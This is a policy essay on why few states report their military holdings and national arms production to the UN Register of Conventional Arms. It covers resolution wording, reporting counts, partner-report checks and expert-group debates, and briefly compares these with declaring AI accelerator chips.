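# Why states rarely report arms holdings and national procurement to the UN, and what follows for declaring AI compute

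## What the UN register requests and what it only invites

The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms (the Register) is a voluntary system in which governments report their imports and exports of major weapons each year. The UN General Assembly created it in December 1991 through resolution 46/36 L, by 150 votes to none with two abstentions. Iraq had built up a very large arsenal during the 1980s, mostly bought abroad, and had invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The resolution does not name Iraq, but its first line concerns "excessive and destabilizing arms build-ups".

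The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) runs the Register. By 31 May each year, governments report figures for the previous calendar year. The core of a report is the state's transfers, meaning its arms imports and exports. A government may also add its military holdings, the weapons its armed forces possess on a given date, and its procurement through national production, the weapons they acquired from domestic industry during the year. Few governments add either. A government asked to declare its AI accelerators, the chips built for training and running AI models, would face the same choice. It could report the chips that crossed its border or the chips it has. The UN has asked governments for both kinds of information about weapons for more than thirty years.

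The Register covers seven categories of weapon, which UNODA currently lists as: battle tanks; armoured combat vehicles; large-calibre artillery systems; combat aircraft, including armed drones; attack helicopters, including armed rotary-wing drones; warships; and missiles and missile launchers. Governments also report transfers of small arms and light weapons under the UN's "seven-plus-one" formula. Each category has a technical threshold. A battle tank, for example, weighs at least 16.5 tonnes unladen and carries a gun of at least 75 millimetres. About every three years, a group of governmental experts reviews the Register and can recommend changes to these descriptions. The 2003 group lowered the artillery threshold from 100 to 75 millimetres, according to a later group's report (United Nations, 2016). That later group recommended adding armed drones to the combat aircraft heading.

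### The wording of resolution 46/36 L

Paragraph 7 of the resolution, which a United Nations information booklet (2001) reprints in full, establishes a "universal and non-discriminatory Register" to include data on transfers and information that member states provide on their holdings, national production and relevant policies. In paragraph 9 the Assembly "calls upon all Member States to provide annually" data on imports and exports, and the annex repeats this in the wording that later documents use, "Member States are requested to provide data". In paragraph 10 the Assembly only "invites Member States, pending the expansion of the Register," to send "available background information" on holdings, national production and policies.

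Neither the request to report transfers nor the invitation to report holdings creates a legal duty, because Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations. But the request carries a stronger expectation. The aim for transfers is universal participation, so a government with nothing to report should still file a "nil" return confirming that it neither imported nor exported anything in the seven categories. An empty entry for transfers therefore means that a government did not answer, whereas an empty entry for holdings, which have no nil return, means only that it did not take up an offer. In *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures*, a review of the Register and similar instruments for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Wezeman and Wezeman likewise read "invited" as "a lower level of commitment".

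The word "available" loosens the invitation further by letting each government judge what information it has at hand. The 2001 booklet adds that states may submit background information "in any form they wish" and may ask the UN not to publish their figures on holdings and production. The UN began publishing this information only later. Under the original resolution, the Secretary-General's annual report included the transfer data but only an index of the background information. Other governments could consult the information itself on request. The 1997 expert group recommended printing the volunteered figures in the annual report as well.

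The 1991 resolution treated this arrangement as temporary. Paragraph 8 instructs a panel of technical experts to report on "early expansion of the scope of the Register", including the addition of holdings and national production, and paragraph 11 provides for a further review in 1994. Paragraph 12 asks the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva, to take up the subject "as soon as possible". The expansion did not follow. By 1997 the Assembly was inviting only states "in a position to do so" to supply the figures, and it had changed "pending the expansion" to "pending further development". The UN General Assembly's *Transparency in armaments* (2022) still invites states in a position to do so to supply the figures "as part of their background information".

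The most recent resolution changes this wording. UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), the yearly letter asking governments for their reports, quotes resolution 80/28 of 1 December 2025, in which the Assembly "calls upon Member States in a position to do so to voluntarily provide" information on national production and holdings. The Assembly has always used "calls upon" for transfers, and it has now dropped the phrases about background information and pending development from the paragraph on production and holdings. The request is still weaker than the one for transfers, which contains neither "in a position to do so" nor "voluntarily" and is the only one of the two to include the goal of universal participation. But this is the first real change in the wording since the 1990s. It first applied to the reports due on 31 May 2026, so the reporting record up to 2025 reflects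 the older, weaker invitation.

### What a government fills in

A government reporting an export enters, for each category, the importing state and the number of items. Two more columns are for the state of origin, if that is not the exporter, and any intermediate location. The last column, "Remarks", is for a description of the item and comments. The import form is the same, except that it has the exporting state in place of the importing one. For example, a full entry in Canada's return for 2014, as published by the United Nations, lists 20 battle tanks exported to Germany, with the type given as Leopard 2A6M and a comment that the delivery repaid a loan of tanks from 2007.

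Only the number and the partner state are essential, so Canada could have written just "Germany, 20". Governments decide whether to complete the "Remarks" column because, according to the booklet, "security and other relevant concerns" may prevent them from doing so.

The forms for the optional data are shorter still. UNODA's *Standardized form for reporting information on procurement through national production* (2026) has one column for the number of items in each category and two for remarks. Its form for holdings, the Spanish-language *Formulario normalizado para la presentación de informes sobre las existencias* (2026), has the same columns, and neither form has a place to name another state.

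| | Transfers | Military holdings | National production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in the 1991 resolution | Requested | Invited | Invited |
| Number of items per category | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other state involved | Yes | No | No |
| Type or model | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| "Nil" return | Yes | No | No |
| What the number measures | Flow over a year | Stock at a date | Flow over a year |

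The current form for national production has ten lines, including the subdivisions for drones and portable anti-aircraft missiles. A government could meet the invitation with ten numbers a year for its production and about as many for its holdings. The forms have no columns for where the weapons are, which units have them or how many are fit for use, and a tank built fifty years ago counts the same as a new one. The length of the paperwork is unlikely to be what deters governments, although a defence ministry still has to collect the figures from its services and decide which vehicles meet the definitions.

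Under the Register, a transfer involves a change of both title to the equipment and control over it. An army that ships tanks to its own base in another country has not made a transfer. If it then gives those tanks to the host government, that is a transfer, even though the tanks stay where they are.

### Stocks and flows

Holdings are a stock, a quantity held at a date. Imports, exports and production are flows, quantities added or removed over a period. Simple bookkeeping connects them. A country's holdings at the end of a year equal its holdings at the start, plus what it built and imported, minus what it exported and what it retired (scrapped, lost or destroyed). Rearranged to isolate production, this gives:

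production = change in holdings − imports + exports + retirements

Suppose a state has 300 tanks in January and 340 in December. During the year it imported 30, exported none and scrapped 10. Its holdings rose by 40, so its own factories supplied 40 − 30 + 0 + 10 = 20 tanks. Anyone with the state's two holdings declarations and its figures for trade and retirements can work this out, even if the state does not report it.

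A government that declares its holdings every year therefore also discloses its production, if others know its trade and its retirements. The Register already collects data on trade. Retirements are harder to learn, but an observer who doesn't know them can still calculate a minimum for production. Without the 10 scrapped tanks, the sum comes to 10, so the state must have built at least 10, because retirements cannot be negative.

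Inferring holdings from transfers and production is much less reliable than the reverse. A state that reports its transfers and production but never its holdings reveals how much it added each year, but not how much it started with. Twenty new tanks are a large addition to a force of 100 and a small one to a force of 3,000. If the state declares its holdings even once, an observer can update the total for as long as the state keeps reporting transfers and production. A government that wants to keep its total secret therefore has the most to lose from its first declaration of holdings.

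Exports complicate the arithmetic because many exported tanks go straight from the factory to the foreign buyer and never enter the exporter's own forces. If a state builds 50 tanks, ships 30 abroad and delivers 20 to its army, with no imports or retirements, its holdings rise by 20. Adding the 30 exports gives 50, the whole output of its industry. Procurement through national production in the Register's sense is 20, so an observer estimating it has to leave out the 30 tanks the army never held. Errors in the trade figures also distort the estimate. If the supplier in the first example reported delivering 45 tanks where the importer reported 30, an observer who trusted the supplier would put home production at 5 instead of 20.

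### Partner reports

Discrepancies of that kind come to light because each transfer involves two governments. The 1991 annex provides that import data shall name the supplying state and export data the recipient, so each side's report can be used to check the other's, which is called a partner report. When Canada reported exporting 20 Leopards to Germany, it also put Germany's acquisition on record, including the model, whether or not Germany reported it.

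The check is imperfect. Wezeman and Wezeman compared the two sides' reports for 2019 and found that exporters recorded 445 armoured combat vehicles going to 11 states that also took part in the Register, while importers recorded 100 such vehicles from 5 participating exporters. They suggest that governments may interpret the weapon categories differently, or disagree about what a transfer is and when it occurs. The form allows a government to count a transfer when the equipment leaves the exporter's territory, when it arrives, or when title or control changes hands, so the exporter and importer can report a vehicle that sails in December and lands in January in different years. A mismatch needs explaining, but it does not show which side is right.

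Both governments can also leave a transfer out of their reports. Wezeman and Wezeman list 2019 deliveries that other sources record but neither side reported, including an estimated 12 combat aircraft and 12 attack helicopters from Russia to Egypt and 24 armoured vehicles from Germany to Austria. To keep a transfer secret, each government depends on the other not to disclose it.

If a government declares that it holds 340 tanks, no other government files a matching report to check the figure against, and if it declares nothing, no other report will fill the gap. Other governments may have estimates from satellites or spies, but they have no records of their own, because holding tanks involves no transaction with them. The same is true when an army buys a tank from a factory in its own country.

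A register of transfers therefore reveals more about countries that import their arms than about those that make their own. Two neighbours might each add 50 tanks to their armies in the same year. The first has no tank industry and buys from abroad. The Assembly requests a report from both the buyer and the seller, and either report is enough to make the purchase public. The second orders its tanks at home, and no government is requested to report the purchase, so only the first country's new tanks appear in the Register's core data. If the second country also sells tanks abroad, its export reports show what its industry can build, but not how many tanks its own army received.

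An importer that files no report can still have its purchases disclosed by its suppliers. UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90 percent of the volume of the global arms trade, and attributes this to fairly consistent reporting by the largest exporters. For 2019, seven of the ten largest importers filed no report, but eight of the ten largest exporters did, which made much of what those importers bought visible. A cooperative supplier can keep a purchase out of the Register, as happened with Egypt's Russian aircraft. The 2019 expert group wanted states that make their own weapons to be held to "the same standard of transparency" as states that buy them abroad, and governments have argued over this in successive reviews. The present rules let states with large arms industries decide whether to meet that standard.

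## How many states report holdings and national production

In the years for which counts exist, between 16 and 32 governments declared their military holdings, and between 7 and 29 reported what they bought from their own industry. The highest figure is about one-sixth of UN members, and both numbers have fallen since the early 2000s.

The counts below are grouped by data year, the calendar year the figures describe, so the 2001 row covers reports that arrived in 2002 or later. In the last two columns, the first percentage is the share of all reports and the second is the share of today's 193 UN members. The UN had slightly fewer members before 2011, so the older membership shares are a little too low.

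| Data year | Date of count | All reports | With military holdings | With national production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | July 2003 | 94 (49% of members) | Not stated | Not stated |
| 1997 | March 1999 | 97 (50%) | 32 (33%; 17%) | Not stated |
| 2001 | July 2003 | 126 (65%) | 31 (25%; 16%) | 29 (23%; 15%) |
| 2005 | July 2006 | 101 (52%) | 25 (25%; 13%) | 17 (17%; 9%) |
| 2017 | July 2018 | 36 (19%) | 16 (44%; 8%) | 7 (19%; 4%) |
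| 2018 | August 2020 | 43 (22%) | 18 (42%; 9%) | 9 (21%; 5%) |
| 2024 | February 2026 | 75 (39%) | Not stated | Not stated |

The rows for 1992 and 2001 come from the United Nations report of the 2003 expert group, which charts the background information for every year but gives exact numbers in its text only for 2001. The 1997 row comes from *The UN Register of Conventional Arms* (Chalmers and Greene 1999), a progress report by two University of Bradford researchers. The 2018 row comes from *Transparency in Arms Procurement* (Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman 2020), a SIPRI study based on the Register's online database. The last row is the number of reports received in 2025, from UNODA (2026), which gives only the total.

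The Secretary-General's reports for 2005 and 2017 list what each government sent but give no totals. In the 2005 list, 25 governments have a "yes" under holdings and 17 have one under production. Another four answered "nil" for production and are not included in the 17. These counts are approximate. Estonia has a "yes" for production because it entered the names of weapons it held in the production column, and New Zealand's holdings appear in an index of documents but not in the list. The 2017 index uses ticks, with 16 under holdings and 7 under production. Poland reported that year, but its row has no ticks.

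### Late reports

The date of a count matters because many governments miss the May deadline, including some that declare holdings. After the United Nations published its main report for 2010, 23 more replies arrived. Its index marks seven of these as including holdings, but the correct number is eight, because Belgium's entry is blank even though its figures appear a few pages later. For 2014, the United Nations recorded 12 late replies, and six of them, including one from the United States, declared holdings of major weapons. A seventh, from Trinidad and Tobago, is marked as including holdings but lists only small arms and light weapons.

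A count made in July, when the main report appears, is likely to be too low. The counts for 2005 and 2017 both come from July reports, about two months after the deadline, so they can be compared fairly. The counts for 2001 and 2018 can also be compared, because both date from about 14 months after the deadline. Between 2001 and 2018, total reports fell by 66 percent, reports with holdings by 42 percent and reports with national production by 69 percent. The falls between 2005 and 2017 were similar, at 64, 36 and 59 percent.

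Both comparisons suggest that reporting on holdings held up better than reporting on the rest of the Register. Reporting on national production fell about as steeply as reporting overall, though part of that fall may come from a difference in counting. If the 2003 group included "nil" answers in its 29 production reports, the comparable figure for 2005 would be 21 instead of 17.

### Growth in the 1990s

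The Register began with more participants than many had expected. By mid-November 1993, 82 governments had reported for the first year, and the mid-November count rose to 84, 87 and 92 over the next three years (Chalmers and Greene, *Developing the UN Register*, 1997). It fell to 90 in 1997 and reached 95 in 1998.

The number of states providing background information grew alongside the totals. *The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms* (Keith 1997) names 34 states that sent something beyond the transfer forms for 1995. The list includes states that sent only a diplomatic note or a policy document, so at most 34 disclosed holdings or production. Chalmers and Greene give firmer numbers for the next two years. They counted 35 states with background information among the reports filed in 1997, of which 31 gave their holdings, and 36 among those filed in 1998, of which 32 did.

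Most of the states that reported holdings or national procurement were rich countries. Of the 29 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), 23 reported one or both in 1997. With so many OECD members already taking part, further growth had to come mainly from other states, and there was little of it. The 2003 group welcomed the increase in background information over the Register's first ten years, but most of that increase must have come early, since 31 states declared holdings for 2001, no more than had done so for 1996.

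The states that reported holdings changed from year to year, so the total can stay steady even as some governments start reporting and others stop. In 1998, Australia, Tajikistan and Venezuela declared holdings for the first time, while Argentina, Macedonia and Slovakia left them out after including them the year before.

The declarations also became more informative. In 1998 Britain and Germany for the first time named the types of weapon they held, in every category except missiles, and almost half of the states that declared holdings now did the same. For 2001, according to the 2003 group, a "significant majority" of the states that supplied background information gave models and types. Most governments still gave at most a total for missiles.

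### Publication and its effect

The official copy of the holdings data was available only "in a filing cabinet at the UN Headquarters in New York", as Chalmers and Greene put it, until the UN began to print the data and post them on its website in 1998. The Bradford Arms Register Studies, a series from Chalmers and Greene's university, also reprinted the data in full.

Publication did not visibly change how many states declared their holdings. The number was 31 in the last year before publication, 32 in the first year after it and 31 again for 2001. Chalmers and Greene had hoped in 1997 that publication would help to make the reporting of holdings and procurement an "informal norm", while others might have feared that it would scare governments off. The governments already willing to send the figures seem not to have minded publication. They had little reason to, since outsiders could already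 read the figures in the Bradford series. We can infer less about governments that had never declared their holdings, except that the example of the others did not lead many of them to start.

The UN has since moved towards an online-only system. The share of reports filed through its web tool rose from 20 percent in 2012, when the tool was introduced, to 85 percent in 2018. That year the UN also stopped printing addenda with late reports and instead put those reports in the online database, in whatever language the government had used. The UN still issued a 157-page consolidated report in July 2025. In February 2026, UNODA told governments that their submissions would be made public through the database, which adds new reports automatically, and linked this to UN80, a UN-wide reform effort.

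If the database replaces the annual report, new figures will appear sooner, but changes over time will be harder to measure because the count will no longer be fixed at a known date, as it is in a printed index, and will change whenever a late report comes in. In 2020, UNODA also told Wezeman and colleagues that technical problems might have kept some submissions out of the database, so their count of 43 reports for 2018 may be too low.

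### Why the total fell

Reports to the Register rose from 84 for 1998 to 126 for 2001. Most of the increase came from governments with nothing to declare. For 2001, 77 of the 126 reports were nil returns, and the other 49 recorded imports or exports. The number of Pacific island states reporting rose from 3 for 1999 to 13 for 2000, and the number of African states rose from 3 for 1998 to 17 for 2001. The UN had just introduced a simplified nil form, and from 2001 it held regional workshops with funding from Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands.

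These new participants raised the total but added little information about holdings. Many were small states with few or none of the weapons the Register covers. Their reports made the Register look like a better source on national arsenals than it was.

The number of nil returns later fell almost as quickly as it had risen. In July 2006 the United Nations reported that it could no longer pay for the workshops. That year's 101 reports, covering 2005, included 60 nil returns. By July 2018 the UN had received one nil return for 2017, a "rolling" return from Luxembourg. A government can file a rolling return once to cover three years if it expects no transfers in that time. The total number of reports fell by 65 between the two counts, and the drop in nil returns accounts for 59 of those.

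The number of governments reporting at least one import or export of major weapons fell much less than overall participation, from 49 for 2001 to 41 for 2005 and 31 for 2017. The drop in participation therefore came mostly from small states with nothing to report. The end of the workshops may have contributed, but the timing alone cannot establish that.

In the table, the share of reports that include holdings rose from 25 percent for 2005 to 44 percent for 2017, while the number of such reports fell from 25 to 16. The share rose because the small states that used to send nil returns had stopped reporting, and most of them had never declared holdings, not because governments had become more open.

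Leaving out the nil returns gives a better measure of governments' willingness to report holdings and national production. Of the 41 governments that reported transfers of major weapons for 2005, 22 (54 percent) also declared their holdings. For 2017, 16 of 31 (52 percent) did, so the share hardly changed in 12 years. The share that reported national production fell from 39 percent (16 of 41) to 23 percent (7 of 31).

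### Governments that stopped

The lists for 2005 and 2017 name each government, so individual states can be compared. Of the 25 states that declared holdings for 2005, 13 did so again for 2017. Of the other 12, six had filed no report of any kind by July 2018, five reported transfers but not holdings, and one, Poland, has a blank row. Three states that were not on the 2005 list declared holdings for 2017.

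About half of the lost declarations came from governments that had stopped reporting altogether or were late. Only five of the 12 had kept reporting transfers while dropping their holdings, as we would expect of states that were reluctant to disclose stocks in particular. Some of the gaps were temporary. Belgium, one of the five, reported its holdings again for 2018, as did Poland and the Netherlands, which had filed nothing by July 2018.

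The record for national production looks different. All seven governments that reported it for 2017 had also done so for 2005. Ten others had reported it for 2005 but not for 2017. Six of those ten still reported their transfers, so most had left out this one item rather than stopped reporting altogether. Some may have decided to withhold it. Others may have taken no deliveries from domestic factories that year, as Italy reported for 2014 by entering "nil" in all seven categories.

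These comparisons cover only governments that were once willing to report this information, and most UN members never have been. The states that declared holdings for 2017 were 11 European countries, Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States. None were in Africa, the Middle East or mainland Asia.

### What the 2018 reports contained

The most detailed breakdown for a single year comes from Wezeman and colleagues. All 43 governments in their count reported on transfers, and 20 of them added background information:

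| Contents of the report, 2018 data | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Transfers, holdings and national production | 7 |
| Transfers and holdings | 11 |
| Transfers and national production | 2 |
| Transfers only | 23 |

Twice as many governments declared holdings as reported production, even though only holdings directly reveal the size of an arsenal, which governments may want to hide. One reason is that far more countries have weapons than make them. Most of the 23 states that reported only transfers have no arms industry able to produce most or any of the weapons in the Register's categories, so they are probably not hiding anything when they leave the production column blank.

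At most 11 of the 23 could therefore have left a substantial arms industry out of their reports. Some of the 11 states that reported only transfers and holdings may have had one too. Even if all of them did, no more than 22 reporting states omitted significant production figures, while nine supplied theirs. The share of reporting states with an arms industry that disclosed production was therefore probably well above the 21 percent in the first table, and at least 29 percent (9 of 31).

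There is no official nil return for production, so it is hard to do better than such bounds. In 2005, four governments wrote "nil" anyway, and Austria added "no domestic production" for most categories. If every government with nothing to report did the same, a blank would suggest that a government had production it did not report.

A blank under holdings is more informative, since almost every country with armed forces has some of the weapons in question. The 2003 group did note that some states own no equipment in the seven categories, which is likely true of several of the small islands and microstates that used to send nil returns. But a government that compiles its imports and exports of tanks, aircraft and ships generally has at least a few of its own, so most of the 23 states that reported only transfers for 2018 could have declared holdings but did not.

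Of the 18 governments that declared holdings for 2018, 12 (two-thirds) described the weapons and six gave only a number per category. Wezeman and colleagues regard a number alone as plainly inadequate, because each category covers such a wide range of equipment. The proportion describing their weapons was higher than the "almost half" of 1998, so the governments still reporting were, on the whole, among the more forthcoming.

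### The latest totals

UNODA wrote in its letter of February 2026 that 75 governments sent reports in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The UN's disarmament yearbook, also published by UNODA, gives 65 for 2024, down from 74 in 2023. UNODA does not explain why its two figures for 2024 differ. Most likely, the yearbook's count closed earlier and six more reports then came in. Gaps of this size are common in the Register. The count for the 1997 data rose from 93 in September 1998 to 95 in November and 97 in March 1999, and the 2003 group put it at 98.

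Whether participation appears to be falling or rising depends on which figures are used. The number of reports fell by nine between 2023 and 2024 according to the yearbook, but by only three according to the letter, which also records a larger rise in 2025. Reporting was probably close to flat over the three years, at between 71 and 75 reports a year. By these counts, 2024 was not the lowest year on record, since both 65 and 71 are well above the 36 and 43 found for 2017 and 2018, even allowing for reports missing from those two years.

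The recovery since then need not mean that governments have become more willing to disclose their holdings. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty, a 2013 agreement on regulating the international arms trade, can now tick a box on their annual treaty report to have it shared with UNODA as the basis for a Register submission. The treaty's members introduced this option to reduce "reporting fatigue", and it makes participation easier. But treaty reports cover exports and imports, so a government that submits only its treaty report is counted as participating without providing any information on holdings or production. UNODA did not say in its letter how many of the 75 reports contained either.

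### What the counts leave open

A government can fail to report for reasons unrelated to its arsenal. China reported its transfers in each of the Register's first five years, then stopped in 1998. Chalmers and Greene recount that it was protesting the United States' practice of listing arms exports to Taiwan in its return, not the Register's demands for transparency. Several Arab states stayed away because the Register leaves out nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The totals do not distinguish these boycotts from cases where a foreign ministry lost track of the deadline.

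The 2003 group also listed more mundane causes, including a lack of staff and money, bureaucratic obstacles and doubts about whether the Register mattered to a country's own security. It was explaining missed reports in general, and any of these causes would keep a government from reporting either its transfers or its holdings. They cannot explain why a government would report its transfers every year but never its holdings, since that government has the staff, knows the deadline and takes the Register seriously enough to reply.

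The states that do declare are also not a reliable guide to how willing others would be. European governments already exchange data on part of their holdings each year through the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, in reports closed to the public. Because they have already compiled many of the figures and shown them to their neighbours, sending totals to the UN as well takes little extra work and gives up little secrecy. A government outside any such arrangement might be officially disclosing its arsenal for the first time to anyone when it first declares to the UN.

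## What governments have said in the reviews of the register

The resolution that created the Register treated holdings and national production as data that would soon join transfers in the core of each report. Groups of governmental experts completed eleven reviews between 1994 and 2025. Any of these groups could have recommended that the General Assembly request this information on the same footing as transfers, but the Assembly still has not done so. The groups' reports are the main official record of the reasons, but they have to be read carefully because of how the groups work.

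### How the expert groups decide

The Secretary-General appointed experts from 22 states in 2000, 24 in 2003 and 16 in 2016. Most experts are diplomats or defence officials. Each group holds three sessions in New York or Geneva and approves its report by consensus, so a single member can block a recommendation.

The reports seldom show who objected to what. In the United Nations report of the 2003 review, the group acknowledged "different viewpoints existing within the Group" on national production but did not say who held them. The 2016 group often used the phrase "the view was noted".

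China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all had experts in the 2000, 2003, 2016 and 2019 groups, according to the United Nations press release *Group of Governmental Experts Concludes Its Work* (2019). All six have large arms industries, so they would have more to disclose if the UN requested production data. This gave them a motive to block such a request, and their seats in the groups gave them the means. That doesn't show that any of them did so, and the United Kingdom and Germany were volunteering detailed figures on their holdings by 1998.

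Many members also came from governments that do not declare their holdings. At least eight of the 16 states in the 2016 group had not declared their holdings for 2017 by July 2018: Chile, China, Colombia, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Singapore, South Korea, and Trinidad and Tobago. Their experts would have been recommending that every state declare its holdings when their own governments did not.

Outside the groups, few governments have put their reasons in writing. After the 2013 review, the Assembly asked all member states for their views on the Register and its further development. According to the UN report of the 2016 review, only China, Germany, Jamaica, Lebanon, Qatar and the European Union replied between 2013 and 2015.

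Votes in the Assembly are also a poor guide to whether states will report. By 2016 no state had voted against a resolution on the Register, and 163 states had supported one in 2011, 2013 or both. Of these, 69 filed no report of any kind between 2011 and 2015, and eight had never filed one. Even among the 96 states that co-sponsored the 2011 resolution, 24 did not report in those five years. Governments evidently find it easy to endorse transparency in general, so their declared support for wider reporting may be weak evidence of what they would disclose.

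### What the groups proposed and agreed

The reviews did change the Register, but mostly in other ways:

| Review | Holdings and national production | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | No agreement on any proposal | None to the Register's scope |
| 1997 | Publication of volunteered figures; no change in status | Deadline moved from 30 April to 31 May |
| 2000 | Debate on equal footing; no agreement | Simplified nil form; regional workshops |
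| 2003 | No agreement on raising their status | Lower artillery threshold; portable anti-aircraft missiles added |
| 2006 | No change in status | Warship threshold cut from 750 to 500 tonnes; optional form for small arms transfers |
| 2009 | No change in status | Adjustments to the reporting forms |
| 2013 | No change in status | Guidance on reporting armed drones |
| 2016 | Debate on equal footing for production; no change in status | Separate form for small arms transfers, on trial; armed drones named under combat aircraft |

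Every extension of scope in the last column added a type of weapon or lowered a size threshold, and all of them apply to transfers. The groups did not extend the request to weapons that governments buy at home or already have.

The 1997 decision was the only early success for background information. It changed what the UN did with figures that governments had already chosen to send, and governments were not asked for more. That may be why the group could agree on it but not on technical adjustments to the seven weapon categories.

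The proposal for equal footing also narrowed over time. The 2000 group debated requesting both holdings and production on the same basis as transfers, according to the United Nations report of that review. At least one member suggested starting with production. By 2003 the debate on equal footing was mainly about production, and the group "considered the significance" of holdings separately. The 2016 group examined a proposal that covered production alone. For holdings, it considered only whether an optional form would help governments that wanted to report.

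Even a form for reporting holdings and national procurement took years to produce. In 2003 the group discussed an "illustrative form" for production, but the forms attached to its report cover only transfers and nil returns. In 2016 the next step was still under discussion, although the UN's online reporting tool then contained what the group called a "de facto reporting form" for both kinds of data. The group asked for a technical change so that governments could also upload the figures in their own format.

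### Unequal treatment of importers

The main argument for requesting production data is fairness. The Register's core data cover what a state buys abroad but not at home, although the 1991 resolution had promised a "non-discriminatory" register. In 2016 the experts listed possible reasons for low participation, including the complaint that the Register is "inherently discriminatory" because it requests data on "only one method for acquiring conventional weapons". They did not name the states that made this complaint, and the 2003 group wrote only that "some States attached great importance to this issue".

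One named supporter of equal treatment was Secretary-General Kofi Annan, who said on the Register's tenth anniversary that it would be "a more balanced instrument" if governments gave reporting on production and holdings the same priority as reporting on transfers. At a UN workshop in Bali in February 2003, officials from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), then a group of ten states, also raised the question of giving production and holdings a higher profile. Most of them, however, seem to have preferred a pragmatic approach that would not endanger the Register's future.

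Fairness is a strong argument for requesting production data but a weaker one for requesting data on holdings. The UN already treats importers and producers alike on holdings, inviting both to declare them without requesting it. The argument applies to holdings only indirectly, through what import reports reveal. If a state has no arms industry and has reported its imports since 1992, anyone can add them up to work out much of its present arsenal. The same sum for a major producer leaves out most of what its forces have received. This difference may explain why the campaign for equal treatment settled on production data.

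Governments in the Americas showed that an agreement can, in principle, treat imports and domestic purchases alike. In June 1999 the Organization of American States adopted a convention on transparency in weapons acquisitions, which uses the Register's seven categories. Its parties must give notice of new weapons within 90 days of bringing them into their armed forces, whether the weapons were imported or made domestically. The convention entered into force, though only eight states had ratified it by August 2003.

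Unfairness is less convincing as an explanation for the decline in reporting, because importers had worked under the same unequal rules since 1991 and those rules did not become more unequal after 2008. It could explain why the decline was among importers. The number of governments reporting imports fell from an average of 42 a year in 2008–2011 to 27 in 2012–2015, while the number reporting exports stayed at about 31. But something else must have changed, even if resentment of the rules made it easier for some governments to stop reporting.

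### Security concerns

The groups have usually justified leaving the rules on reporting holdings unchanged by saying that the data are sensitive. The 2003 group recognized that "security concerns, among others" could make it difficult for some states to provide figures on holdings or production. The 2016 group acknowledged the "security sensitivities" of holdings data for some states. Neither group explained what an opponent could learn from the figures or named a state that had raised the concern.

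Declaring a total could expose a state's weakness. A rival could infer from a low number of tanks or aircraft where the state is vulnerable, and from a falling number that it is not replacing its losses. Missiles raise a further problem because an army uses them up in fighting, so others could use the number in storage to estimate how long the state could keep firing. Governments seem to share this concern, since even those that declare their holdings have been least forthcoming about missiles.

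Supporters of openness have replied that secrecy is also risky. In his foreword to the 2000 report, Annan wrote that transparency could reduce "the risk of misunderstanding or miscalculation". A state that overestimates its neighbour's forces may build up its own. This argument applies to states whose arsenals are smaller than others fear, but it is less persuasive for a state whose weakness others have not yet noticed.

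The 2003 group endorsed the option of keeping figures out of the published report, but this offers only limited protection against a rival. The 1991 resolution allowed other governments to consult unpublished figures on request. If they still can, the option keeps the figures from newspapers and researchers but not from the governments most likely to exploit them. If they cannot, the figures can do little to build confidence between governments, which is their purpose.

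Production data should worry governments less than data on holdings, since the number of tanks bought in one year shows how much the force changed, not how large it is. The experts nonetheless mentioned security concerns about both. A possible reason is that production figures also show how fast a country's industry can supply its forces, which matters in a long war. But these figures cover only deliveries to the state's own forces, so they understate the capacity of an industry that exports heavily.

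### Regional rivalry

At UN workshops in Accra and Windhoek in 2002, officials from West and southern Africa said states might not have reported because of "tensions within a subregion", bureaucratic difficulties and worries about national security. They were explaining missing reports on transfers, which are less revealing than holdings. A government that will not confirm its imports because of a hostile neighbour is unlikely to declare its whole arsenal.

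The 2003 group described participation as "markedly low" in areas of tension such as West Asia, and found that states there had not begun discussing any transparency arrangement of their own. The 2013 group called for special efforts to encourage reporting in the Middle East. Lebanon and Qatar were the only states in that region to report between 2012 and 2015.

The Register exists to reduce mistrust, yet governments report least where mistrust is greatest. The experts proposed working through regional bodies to address this. Since a December 1997 decision, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) have shared their Register reports with each other every year, and they can discuss them at annual meetings. Governments in Southeast Asia agreed in 1996 to encourage a similar exchange on a voluntary basis. Both regions already had a standing forum, so their experience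 doesn't show how to start an exchange between states that will not meet.

### The Arab states and nuclear weapons

Egypt and other Arab states have argued that the Register should include weapons of mass destruction, above all nuclear weapons. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and it also makes many of its own conventional arms. The Register's core data cover neither, but they cover most of the major weapons that Arab armies buy. For these governments, the omission of nuclear weapons is therefore closely related to the complaint about importers.

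The 1997 group had already considered proposals on weapons of mass destruction. In December 1999 the Assembly passed two resolutions titled "Transparency in armaments". The first called for an ordinary review. The second, resolution 54/54 I, asked for a report on the Register's "early expansion" and on practical ways to increase transparency about weapons of mass destruction. In the 2000 group, which included experts from Jordan, Iran and Israel, members proposed disclosing nuclear weapons, bombers and other delivery systems, weapons-grade material and production facilities. The United Nations report does not name the states that made these proposals.

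The Assembly had just asked the group to deal with transparency in weapons of mass destruction. The group accepted that the principle of transparency could apply to these weapons, but concluded that the Assembly should deal with the matter because the Register covers only conventional arms. At the 2002 workshop in Windhoek, officials from southern Africa also thought that states should pursue nuclear transparency through another channel.

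The later reports barely mention the question, perhaps partly because of who sat on the groups that wrote them. None of the 2003, 2016 and 2019 groups had an expert from an Arab state, though Arab governments were the ones that held the objection. The lack of discussion in those reports therefore doesn't show that the objection had faded.

It is hard to tell whether the nuclear objection is the real reason for staying out. Five of the states with a seat in all four of those groups have nuclear weapons, and consensus gives each of them a veto, so the demand had little prospect of success. A government that takes part only if the demand is met can keep its conventional forces secret without defending that secrecy. But the complaint that the register is one-sided is reasonable, and a government can make it sincerely while also benefiting from it. Lebanon and Qatar did submit reports, so the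 omission of nuclear weapons did not keep every Arab government away.

### Fear of losing participants

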